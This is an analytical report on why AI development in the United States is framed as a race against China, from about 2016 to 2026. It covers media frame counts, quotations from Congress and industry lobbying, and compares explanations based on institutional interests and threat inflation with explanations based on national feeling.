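# Why AI Development Is Described as a Race Against a Named Rival: Interests, National Feeling and Durability

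## What the race framing says and how it spread after 2017

Although companies, universities and governments in many countries develop artificial intelligence (AI), politicians, executives and journalists in the United States have increasingly described its development since about 2017 as a race between their country and China. The description appears in congressional hearings, newspaper headlines and, since July 2025, the US government's official AI strategy.

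People disagree about why AI development is described as a race. One explanation is that companies, agencies and politicians gain from describing it this way. Another is national feeling, meaning pride in a country's rank and distrust of a rival. Many people who speak of a race would accept neither explanation, because they think they are simply reporting the fact that two powerful states are competing over an important technology. These explanations are partly compatible, but they differ on how long the talk will last. Before comparing them, it helps to know what people claim when they speak of a race, and when and how widely such talk spread.

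### Terms

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some features and so suggests the problem, its cause and its remedy. A speaker invites listeners to think about retraining and wages by presenting AI as a threat to jobs, and about speed by presenting it as a race.

Race framing describes AI development as a contest that a country wins or loses against a named rival country. In January 2026, for example, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the United States "is in an AI arms race with China" (Roll Call, *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*). Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), names no rival, and taken alone it could equally describe a race between Google and OpenAI. Naming a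 rival country matters because voters have little reason to mind which American company comes first.

Institutional interest is what an organisation stands to gain or lose in money, budget, authority, votes or freedom from rules. Race talk often accompanies a possible gain of this kind. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats this line as typical of the case for light rules, which would give developers more freedom.

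Nationalist sentiment covers attachment to one's nation, concern for its rank, and distrust of or hostility to a rival nation. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." He requests nothing in that sentence, which is almost entirely about national rank.

A speaker's wording rarely shows which of these moved them. In 2025 Chris Lehane, head of global affairs at OpenAI, told reporters in Paris that democratic AI was competing with autocratic AI and that the competition was "very real and very serious", as The Independent reported. He was appealing to national values and speaking for a company with a great deal to gain, but his claim may also be correct, so any of the three explanations would fit.

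Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses "AI nationalism" to mean the belief that American companies do necessary work for the country's culture, values and interests. This differs from nationalist sentiment because it is a belief about companies, which neither requires strong feelings about China nor follows from them.

An explanation of the race framing has to account for three separate facts: somebody took it up before it was common, people with other jobs and other politics then adopted it, and it has stayed in use. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a contractor might first speak of a race in order to win a contract, a senator might repeat the word because he distrusts Beijing, and a newspaper might still print it a decade later because its readers recognise it. Dates can show who used the framing first,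 but explaining why others adopted it requires knowing what they believed or stood to gain at the time. Durability is harder to observe. It means how long a framing stays in common use after the conditions that produced it change, so it cannot be tested until they do.

### From the State Council's plan to the AI Action Plan

The usual chronology begins in Beijing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in a publication on AI policy, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017. The main steps are these:

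- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced the goal of making China the world leader in AI, as *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) recounts. The target year was 2030.
- November 2017: Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a security conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030.
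- 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body with Schmidt in the chair, concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," its members wrote. They asked for more research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on equipment for making chips.
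- 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump returned to office. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said that R1 showed "that the race was very competitive".
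- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes the tagline on the cover, "Winning the Race".

The claim came from increasingly official sources. In 2017 Schmidt was an executive giving a forecast at a conference. Four years later he chaired a commission whose conclusions carried federal standing, and by 2025 the claim was the first line of a presidential strategy. DeepSeek gave people who already spoke of a race a Chinese product to cite as an example. The office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, posted a text (2026) saying that Chinese advances such as DeepSeek's had begun to close the gap, and that the administration therefore put more weight on competing with China. That is a plausible account of the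 timing, though it comes from a politician with a side in the matter.

The year 2017 is a doubtful starting point for the race framing. In the autumn of 2016, months before the State Council's plan, Cruz, then chairman of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw AI, opened a hearing by warning against "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments". Later speakers usually name a single rival, so his sentence is perhaps more a precursor to the race framing than a full example of it. Still, at least one influential senator was thinking in these terms before Beijing had published anything for him to react to. The plan probably gave people who already had this worry a document to cite, and narrowed the worry to one country.

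The *Transformer* article that compiles this chronology draws on a paper its writer co-wrote. The article argues that technology companies promoted the race to get contracts and avoid regulation, through lobbying and advertising among other means. The dates are not in doubt, but they do not by themselves prove that the events were all part of one promotional effort.

Objections to the race rhetoric began almost as early as the rhetoric itself. The first sustained warning came from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, a five-page paper for a conference on AI and ethics. They distinguished the narrative of a race from an actual race and assessed the dangers of each, including that developers might cut corners on safety and governance and that the risk of conflict might rise. They also asked what researchers could do in response, and how to describe the rush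 to build powerful AI in a way that encouraged collaboration. They acknowledged that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", such as the competition among industry groups for scarce researchers and the ambitions announced by states such as China.

Others quickly took up the warning. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines, cites it and adds that the race makes precautions and dialogue less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". This is plausible, since a developer who believes in a race may hurry even if nobody is chasing. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since hardened his position. He co-wrote the work behind the *Transformer* article, where he rejects as a "dangerous fiction" the more specific idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage, in which the first to arrive gains lasting dominance. Some of the main critics in this literature have worked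 together for years and cite one another.

### How often the frame appears

The most careful attempts to measure the spread come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre on technology and national security at Georgetown University. CSET published two counts, in August 2020 and May 2021, both concerning what it called the "AI Competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors, "such as governments or ...". Because it includes companies, this category is wider than race framing, and that affects almost everything one can conclude from the numbers.

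The earlier study, *Mainframes*, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It classified each use of the frame as explanation (describing the state of the world), motivation (urging a change) or critique (attacking the frame itself). The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory, though the share that motivated or criticised was rising. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. This finding does not show whether they were driven by interest or conviction. All three had budgets, contracts or authority at stake, but they are also where people who follow AI and China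 closely tend to work.

The finding also rests on few articles. In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) trained software to spot the frame, using articles that CSET supplied and hired annotators labelled. They report that the annotators found the frame in 249 of 3,496 Reuters articles about AI, 43 of 537 from Defense One and 1 of 55 from Foreign Affairs. If this is the set behind *Mainframes*, as seems likely from the totals, that study had fewer than 300 framed articles over eight years, or about three dozen a year. A peak in one year could come from a few months of heavier Reuters coverage. Pairs of annotators agreed on 97 percent of documents, but the frame is so rare that two people marking 7 percent of articles at random would agree about 87 percent of the time.

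A much broader follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources in the LexisNexis database, dated 2012 to 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then used a computer search to find phrases typical of four frames in those articles. To count as Competition, an article had to mention AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". The other three frames were Killer Robots (weapons that choose their own targets), World Without Work (AI replaces human labour) and Economic Gold Rush (AI makes everyone richer).

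| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of 2020 AI articles | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common frame, used about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. Its share fell after 2015 and then levelled out. More than 95 percent of the articles, many of them plain financial reporting, used none of the four frames, so American news in these years described AI development as a race only occasionally.

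It is very uncertain how rare the framing was. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles by hand and found six that the search had wrongly passed over. They took this as reassurance, but the same rate of 2.4 percent across the whole collection would be about 3,000 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 in which the search found any frame at all. Ghosh and Loustaunau's figures also suggest that the search missed many articles: human annotators saw the Competition frame in 649 of 9,984 LexisNexis articles, or 6.5 percent, against 1.4 percent for the computer search. The two sets of articles differ, which may explain part of the gap. The search's 20-character window must explain some of it too, because a writer can easily put a whole clause between "artificial intelligence" and "arms race". The ranking of the frames and their peak years are more trustworthy than the percentages if the search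 missed a similar proportion in every year and for every frame, but nobody has checked this.

The search caught many corporate press releases. PR Newswire, which distributes them, supplied 28 percent of the AI articles and 380 of the 1,702 uses of the Competition frame. Adding the similar services PRWeb and Business Wire brings the number of uses to 509, or three in ten. When a company claims a strategic advantage in AI, it is describing its position against other companies rather than competition with China. AI companies made up 36 percent of the organisations named in Competition articles. Imbrie and colleagues note that the frame "describes both geopolitical and business competition" and recommend that later researchers separate the two. The collection also lacks The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, two of the papers most read in Washington, because LexisNexis did not carry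 them.

Neither count separates talk of China from talk of Google, so the 2015 peak may have had little to do with national rivalry. Otherwise, it would be a serious problem for an account that starts in 2017. It is equally possible that foreign-policy writers were already discussing an AI arms race among states in 2015. Imbrie and colleagues lean toward this second explanation. They suggest that perhaps attitudes hardened among specialists between 2012 and 2015 and general outlets later converged on the same frame. They are right to be tentative, because the evidence on specialist outlets comes from one study and the evidence on general outlets from another, and the two studies used different methods.

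No count on this scale seems to cover the years after 2020, when most of the events in the chronology took place. Other studies are smaller or address different questions. Nguyen and Hekman's *A 'New Arms Race'?* (2022) used word lists to detect frames in 3,055 texts from The Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The American paper was more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper was more inclined to present it as a source of growth and global influence. Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* (2024) examined a 300,000-word sample of how politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public talk about AI in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Four frames dominated, including "Journey-Race" and "War". Industry speakers used Journey-Race very consistently, while campaigners and academics moved between many frames. This is not evidence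 about China, because the Journey-Race frame need not include a national rival. In *Narrative Frames* (2026), a later paper on method, Stone criticises "inconsistent definitions and methodologies" in the study of political metaphor, and the CSET figures support his criticism.

### Use in both parties

The evidence for Congress is mostly quotations. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) comes closest to a count. The group, a technology industry coalition that calls itself centre-left, ran a topic model (software that sorts text by subject) over testimony from 28 hearings on AI in 2023. It found that Republicans were "far more likely" to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour. The announcement gives no figures, and the group's members have a stake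 in how Congress sees AI. But the result does not particularly flatter the industry, and it is a reasonable baseline for 2023, when Republicans used the race framing more than Democrats did.

Democrats were also using the race framing in 2023. C4ISRNET's *Democrats and Republicans see role for government in development of AI* (2023) reports that at a House hearing that December, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, wondered whether respect for individual rights would end up "allowing China to get very far ahead of us". Leach studied some 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held under a Democratic majority in 2023 and 2024, and found similar worries. A senior vice president of the chip-maker Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, contrasted the values of the Chinese Communist Party with open markets and democracy.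 Leach thinks that industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators took them up. Her quotations are consistent with that, but she presents representative passages without reporting how often such statements occurred, and Coons could have formed his view of Beijing before he met any of the witnesses.

By 2026 the language was widespread. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the March keynote at the Hill and Valley Forum, where technology executives meet federal lawmakers, and Munis (2026), in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, names China as that enemy in her headline. At a June hearing, members of both parties backed keeping the American lead over China in AI, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke in January of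 "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race".

The consensus does not extend to policy. Meeks said this to attack the administration for letting some chips go to China, and he wanted stricter export controls. Republicans have used the same race to argue for fewer rules, faster permits and more coal. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, had begun to tire of the line. "It's commonplace," he told a House subcommittee in January 2026, and he worried that members kept repeating it without a strategy.

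## The case that the framing serves interests

Politicians use the race framing to argue for opposite policies. People who explain the framing by interests are not surprised by this, because they think speakers adopt it for what it helps them obtain. The strongest form of this view, which does not require anyone to lie, is that a few organisations gain a great deal when Americans believe in a race, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. The organisations that gain, on this view, also supply much of what the public hears about the danger. Political scientists developed this theory to explain American defence policy, and critics of the AI industry have since applied a very similar one.

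### Friedman's theory of threat inflation

Benjamin Friedman, who studies defence policy, sets out the theory in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He asks why American leaders keep exaggerating foreign dangers when geography, wealth and nuclear weapons make the country's survival almost certain. He calls this threat inflation, meaning speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. The speaker may be honest. Friedman imagines someone warning a beginner skier on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches, using true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The beginner never learns how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

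Friedman's explanation starts from the economist Mancur Olson's point that large groups seldom organise to protect something everyone shares, because each member can leave the work to the others. Small groups with a lot at stake do organise. If a policy brings large gains to a few parties and spreads its cost over every taxpayer, those parties will lobby for it and hardly anyone will lobby against it. The policy can then pass even if it costs the country more than it brings in.

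The same imbalance affects what people know. Finding out whether a foreign threat is serious takes time and gains a single voter almost nothing, so most people reasonably don't bother. Those who gain from the policy gather information, hire experts and try to persuade everyone else. Friedman thinks this problem is especially bad in national security. Few outsiders can observe another country's missiles, so most information about them comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it.

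Over time, the alarm spreads to people who had no part in starting it. New politicians hear it early in their careers and repeat it, either because they believe it or because it is safe. Analysts at think tanks may depend on Pentagon money or hope for a post in the next administration. Friedman says this doesn't necessarily make them dishonest but does make them selective, so they write about how to counter a threat and rarely ask how big it is. He adds that people who choose a career studying weapons are already more likely to see dangers that call for weapons.

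The agencies, contractors and committees that grew up to meet a danger remain when it shrinks. They keep promoting the old threat or look for a similar one, and Friedman thinks they may become more alarmist, because losing the threat endangers them. The alarm should therefore outlast the danger. People start to resist it when the resulting policy burdens them enough to get their attention. Americans who were likely to be drafted for Vietnam, for example, learned more about the war and were more likely to oppose it.

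Friedman wrote about armies and budgets, but his theory applies fairly well to AI safety rules. A rule that makes developers test their models before release protects everyone, while a handful of companies bear its costs. Those companies know the bill in detail, but most of the public has never heard of it. A company that describes the rule as a gift to China gives the public a reason to oppose something it would otherwise ignore. The theory predicts a harder fight over copyright, because letting developers train models freely on protected works would put the cost on publishers and authors, who are organised and also follow legislation.

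One part of the theory fits AI badly. Friedman says defence contractors do little to promote threats in public, because their bias is obvious, and leave this to officers, politicians and the experts they fund. AI executives make the case themselves. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Perhaps executives can do this because listeners treat them as experts on the technology. They also know things the government may not, such as what their unreleased models can do. In this respect they are more like the military in Friedman's theory than like defence contractors.

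### Why open debate may not correct it

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied the American debate of 2002 and 2003 over invading Iraq, in which reporters, experts and the opposition did not expose an exaggerated threat, although one would expect them to in a democracy. The Bush administration claimed that Saddam Hussein could not be deterred, was working with al-Qaeda, was close to acquiring nuclear weapons, and had chemical and biological weapons that he could use against Americans. Kaufmann concluded that virtually none of these claims held up and that nearly all of them could have been refuted with information that existed before the war.

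He distinguishes threat inflation from ordinary caution by four signs, any one of which is enough. The speaker makes claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, makes worst-case claims about many unrelated matters, accepts weaker evidence for alarming reports than for reassuring ones, or argues in a circle. These signs are more useful than general suspicion of the speaker's motives, because a critic can apply them to a particular statement about China and the speaker can respond.

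Kaufmann gives five reasons for the failure of the Iraq debate. The White House changed the question under discussion, controlled secret intelligence, and had more authority on foreign policy than its critics. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did not challenge the White House effectively. The attacks of September 11 had also created a crisis atmosphere. He thinks all but the last are structural features of American politics, so similar failures could happen again.

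Changing the question is the most relevant of these to AI. A group opposed by a settled majority on one issue will probably lose if it argues that issue again. It does better to raise a second issue that divides the majority and persuade people that this is the one that matters. Kaufmann's historical example is the American party of commercial interests, which won only two of fifteen presidential elections between 1800 and 1856 and gained power once slavery, which split its opponents, became the main issue. On Iraq, most experts agreed that the United States could contain Saddam's ambitions in his own region, so the administration raised the possibility of a direct attack on Americans. The technique can work even on people who recognize it, because once they accept that the second issue matters at least as much, they have to vote on what they think about it.

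Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has described shifting the discussion from regulating AI companies to China. He says that policymakers who favour regulation start talking about the need to "beat the Chinese" once he brings up China, according to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft. Andreessen was judging his own persuasiveness, so the effect may be smaller than he thinks, but he plainly expects to gain from mentioning China.

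Kaufmann also explains that opponents rarely fight on the second issue because patriotism makes it hard to argue in public that a foreign rival may not be hostile, and few politicians can risk looking soft on national security. The manoeuvre thus depends on patriotism that its user did not create, so an explanation based on interests is incomplete without some account of national feeling.

Control of secret information applies less well to the AI race. In October 2002 the Bush administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq and kept forty caveats and dissents secret. Nobody in Washington has that much control over the evidence about Chinese AI. Beijing publishes its plans, several Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and China specialists openly dispute what American executives say. The race framing spread anyway, either because its audience does not hear the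 critics or does not care, or because the framing is less exaggerated than the critics think.

### Who promoted the race, and with how much money

A small group of critics has assembled most of the evidence of organised promotion. The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry and openly criticises its power, traces the race argument through disputes over antitrust law, data privacy and public funding in *US-China AI Race* (2023). In 2025 the institute added that companies, which had first invoked the race to avoid regulation, were now also using it to obtain investment and subsidies as firms "too strategically important" to fail. The widest survey is the paper behind the *Transformer* article, *When the Chips are Down: Technology Actors as Power Brokers* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh and the article's writer wrote with Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Hashim edits *Transformer*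 and is the journalist whom Responsible Statecraft quotes saying that lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Because these sources overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

| Date | Sponsor | What the sponsor did | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Sought billions in public money | Transformer, from The New Yorker |
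| September 2021 | Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group | Published a white paper against House antitrust bills on national security grounds | None given | AI Now Institute |
| By 2024 | Meta | Funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that advertised against AI regulation | Over $85 million | Responsible Statecraft |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Paid for a website against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 | None given | Transformer |
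| March 2025 | OpenAI | Sent the government proposals for the AI Action Plan | None | *Mutually Assured Deregulation* |
| August 2025 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz | Launched Leading the Future, a super PAC | Over $100 million raised | Transformer |

Neither of the two large sums shows how much was spent on promoting the race framing. The opinion article says Meta spent $85 million on the American Edge Project, but not how much of it paid for messages about China. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It says it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", but a super PAC's main job is to elect friendly candidates, and it can do that with ads about other issues. The $100 million is strong evidence that the donors care about AI policy, but much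 weaker evidence that they are paying to spread the race framing.

The antitrust campaign is more revealing, because some of the evidence is a private document. In April 2018 an Associated Press photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had brought to a Senate hearing. They included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator asked about splitting up his company. In 2019 his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said publicly that the Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". The lobby group's white paper of September 2021 turned the point into a list of national security objections to four House bills. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to technology companies.

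The AI Now Institute treats the letter as part of the lobbying, and the similar wording makes that likely. But "ties" could range from a salary to a seat at a research centre that takes corporate donations, and a retired general might oppose the bills with neither. The argument did not persuade everyone. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, President Biden said that the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". China's government was also tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, which made it awkward for American companies to claim that their Chinese rivals faced no such pressure.

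The earliest item in the table is also the most damaging, if the account is right. Altman made a claim about a specific Chinese programme to officials who could check it, and asked for money to match the programme. China's published plan of 2017 aimed at leadership in AI, which is very different from a crash project to build AGI. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The episode would meet Kaufmann's first sign of threat inflation, although the evidence is a magazine's report of one official's judgement.

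In its public 2025 submission, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Transformer* counted more than thirty mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal, including those on data centres, government use of AI and training on copyrighted material. OpenAI also argued that state laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.

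Other companies wanted similar things but put less emphasis on China. In the passages that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models and spoke of a "global AI competition" without naming a rival. Amazon appealed to national security and "open markets". Anthropic did name China, mainly when arguing that the government needed to understand what Chinese systems could do. All four companies stood to gain from the Action Plan, so that alone cannot explain why OpenAI cited China in every proposal while Google asked for the same relief in general terms.

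In California, the website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before release, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Responsible Statecraft, opponents of the bill also relied widely on economic arguments about innovation, while the China argument seemed to work best in Washington. If so, the lobbyists were choosing arguments to suit their audience. The veto is also poor evidence for the power of the race framing, since opponents made several other arguments against the bill.

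Military contractors stood to gain more directly. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". *Transformer* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, that Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These companies promoted a threat and then sold products to counter it. The Pentagon may also have had its own reasons to buy, including the war in Ukraine.

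### A benefit is not yet a cause

A group can benefit from something without causing it, as umbrella sellers benefit from rain. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, applied this point to social science in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Social scientists often explain a practice by pointing to the group it helps, but Elster argued that this explains nothing until they show how the benefit feeds back and keeps the practice going. Without that link, almost any practice counts as explained, because most practices help somebody powerful.

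*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, examines the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that the claim rests on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that speed makes a country safer. For example, he says that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so nobody should trade permanent safety for such a short lead. Because the assumptions are false, he concludes, the claim persists "because it serves powerful interests". But false claims can persist for other reasons, and Abiri names one himself when he includes "a public primed to see competition everywhere" among those the claim satisfies.

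Abiri also describes similar talk in Beijing, where American lobbyists have no say. A leading Chinese computer scientist has called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers, and China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He means the specific story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance, while Abiri's examples concern AI competition in general, so both may be right. Neither point settles the motive, since Americans could have constructed the story because they feared it was true.

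The sociologist Steve Woolgar raised a further difficulty in *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science* (1981). Analysts who explain what people say by their interests tend to treat those interests as facts to be discovered, when the analysts have in effect chosen which ones to attribute. This is a problem in debates about AI because a critic can find an interest to fit almost any position after the fact. If a company supports export controls, the critic can say that it wants to hobble its rivals, and if it opposes them, that it wants sales.

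People on both sides of the argument accuse each other of serving someone else's interests. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that Senator Bernie Sanders was "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign by calling for more regulation, and critics answer that Kelly speaks for Meta. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which the article lists among those who shaped Biden's policy of containing China. One could therefore explain the critics' views by their interests as easily as OpenAI's. The remedy is to identify the interest in advance, from contracts or pending bills, and then show how it led to the talk of a race. It could have done so in three ways.

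Sponsors may promote the race deliberately because they expect to gain from it. The evidence for this is good. Zuckerberg's notes, the SB 1047 website and the OpenAI submission each tie the China argument to a particular outcome the company wanted, and Andreessen has described the effect he expects. In 2016 Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square while Facebook was courting Beijing, and by 2018 he was warning senators about Chinese competitors. His public position seems to have followed the company's prospects. None of this shows that the speakers disbelieved what they said, since people often choose to voice whichever of their beliefs helps them most. If sponsors are choosing the framing deliberately, they can also be expected to drop it quickly when it stops helping them.

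**Selection of useful speakers.** Funders and governments may give money and jobs to people who already believe in the race, which then helps those people reach a larger audience. Nobody has to plan this. Friedman quotes the congressman Les Aspin on military spending, where many separate decisions "have the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one". Selection is also the kind of feedback that Elster asked for, because the framing brings resources to people who use it, and those resources help them keep using it.

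Some examples are suggestive. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, ceased operations on 1 October 2021. That month its chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it with him, started the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with the same stated goals. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Karp, co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum to counter Chinese influence on American technology and later became an under secretary of state. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to head the White House science office.

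But governments usually hire people who know a field, and in AI many of those people work in the industry. To show that people were hired for believing in the race, one would have to find equally qualified people who doubted it and did not get the jobs, and the research for this report did not make that comparison. Schmidt's commission also does not look as if it was picked to please large companies, since it called the concentration of AI in a few firms a threat to American competitiveness. And selection need not serve an institutional interest. Open Philanthropy funded fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies because it worried about global catastrophes. If its grants helped to spread the race framing, the selection was based on conviction.

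**Sincere belief shaped by position.** People may come to believe in the race because of where they work or what they own. The evidence for this is the weakest, since showing it would take a record of what people privately thought before and after they changed jobs. The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shows how hard it is to tell whether an interest shaped a belief. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in AI and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He published the belief first, so the fund probably did not cause it, though the fund gives him a reason not to change his mind. An interest of this kind could make a framing last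 even if it played no part in starting it.

Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that a belief shaped by someone's position need not benefit people in that position. Race talk has helped to justify export controls on advanced chips, and the AI Now Institute notes that these controls left Nvidia and the software company Oracle "deeply unhappy" because they closed off a large market.

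## The case that national feeling sustains the framing

American officials imposed the export controls even though they hurt Nvidia, which suggests that the race framing has supporters whom no company recruited. People who explain the framing by national feeling go further and argue that Americans see China as a rival because of how they see their own country, and would do so no matter who profited. In their view, senators and newspapers would still describe AI as a race if every sponsor stopped promoting the framing, because their audiences would still see news from Beijing as part of a race. Scholars of framing use the word "resonance" for this fit between a frame and what its audience already believes and feels.

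National feeling could come from a preference for compatriots, concern for national rank, old images of a threatening Asia, or a belief that the United States has a mission in the world. Experiments support the preference for compatriots, and archives document the concern for rank. Much less evidence connects the images of Asia or the belief in a mission to AI.

### Compatriots and rivals

The most useful experiment is about trade. For *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) surveyed 3,170 Americans in October 2013, asking among other things whether they thought their country superior and whether trade helped or hurt jobs at home and abroad. About two months later, 2,350 of them read about a trade policy said to be under consideration. They were randomly assigned to read that the policy would bring jobs to the United States and cost the trading partner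 jobs, do the reverse, or bring jobs to both. The number of jobs also varied, up to a thousand.

People strongly favoured their own country. Average support for a policy was 69 percent higher when Americans gained jobs. Only 22 percent supported a policy under which one American would lose a job and a thousand foreigners would gain one. Even people who rejected the idea that their country was superior favoured it, though much less strongly than those who accepted the idea.

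Most people did not want the other country to lose, however. As long as Americans gained, average support was practically the same whether the trading partner gained or lost. But people who scored high on social dominance orientation, which measures how much someone values hierarchy over equality, preferred the policy that hurt the partner. So did people who saw trade as zero-sum, meaning that one country's gain is another's loss, who made up about half the sample.

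A race is zero-sum because only one country can win it. These results suggest that the race framing should appeal most to those two groups, while other Americans would mainly want their own country to do well out of AI. Preferring one's compatriots is therefore not enough to make people see AI development as a race. They must also believe that China's gain is America's loss, and they may have learned this from politicians. One example is Trump's 2018 tweet that "trade wars are good, and easy to win", quoted in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*.

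Mutz and Kim also suggest that talk of winners and losers produces some of the hostility. When they asked participants what had gone through their minds, 23 percent favoured Americans or disparaged foreigners when both countries gained jobs, compared with 35 percent when only the United States gained and 53 percent when only the partner did. The race framing may therefore create part of the feeling that is supposed to explain it. The study was about jobs and trading partners in 2013, so applying it to AI and China is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

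### National rank

Musgrave and Nexon, in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, ask why President Kennedy spent so much on landing astronauts on the Moon. The Apollo programme cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. They argue that a leading country needs others to accept its lead, and that when that lead is in doubt, its leaders will spend heavily on a visible success in whatever field people are using to compare countries, even if the success has little military or commercial value. They find the same pattern in the treasure fleets that a Chinese emperor sent around the Indian Ocean from 1405. He had seized the throne from his nephew and wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge him.

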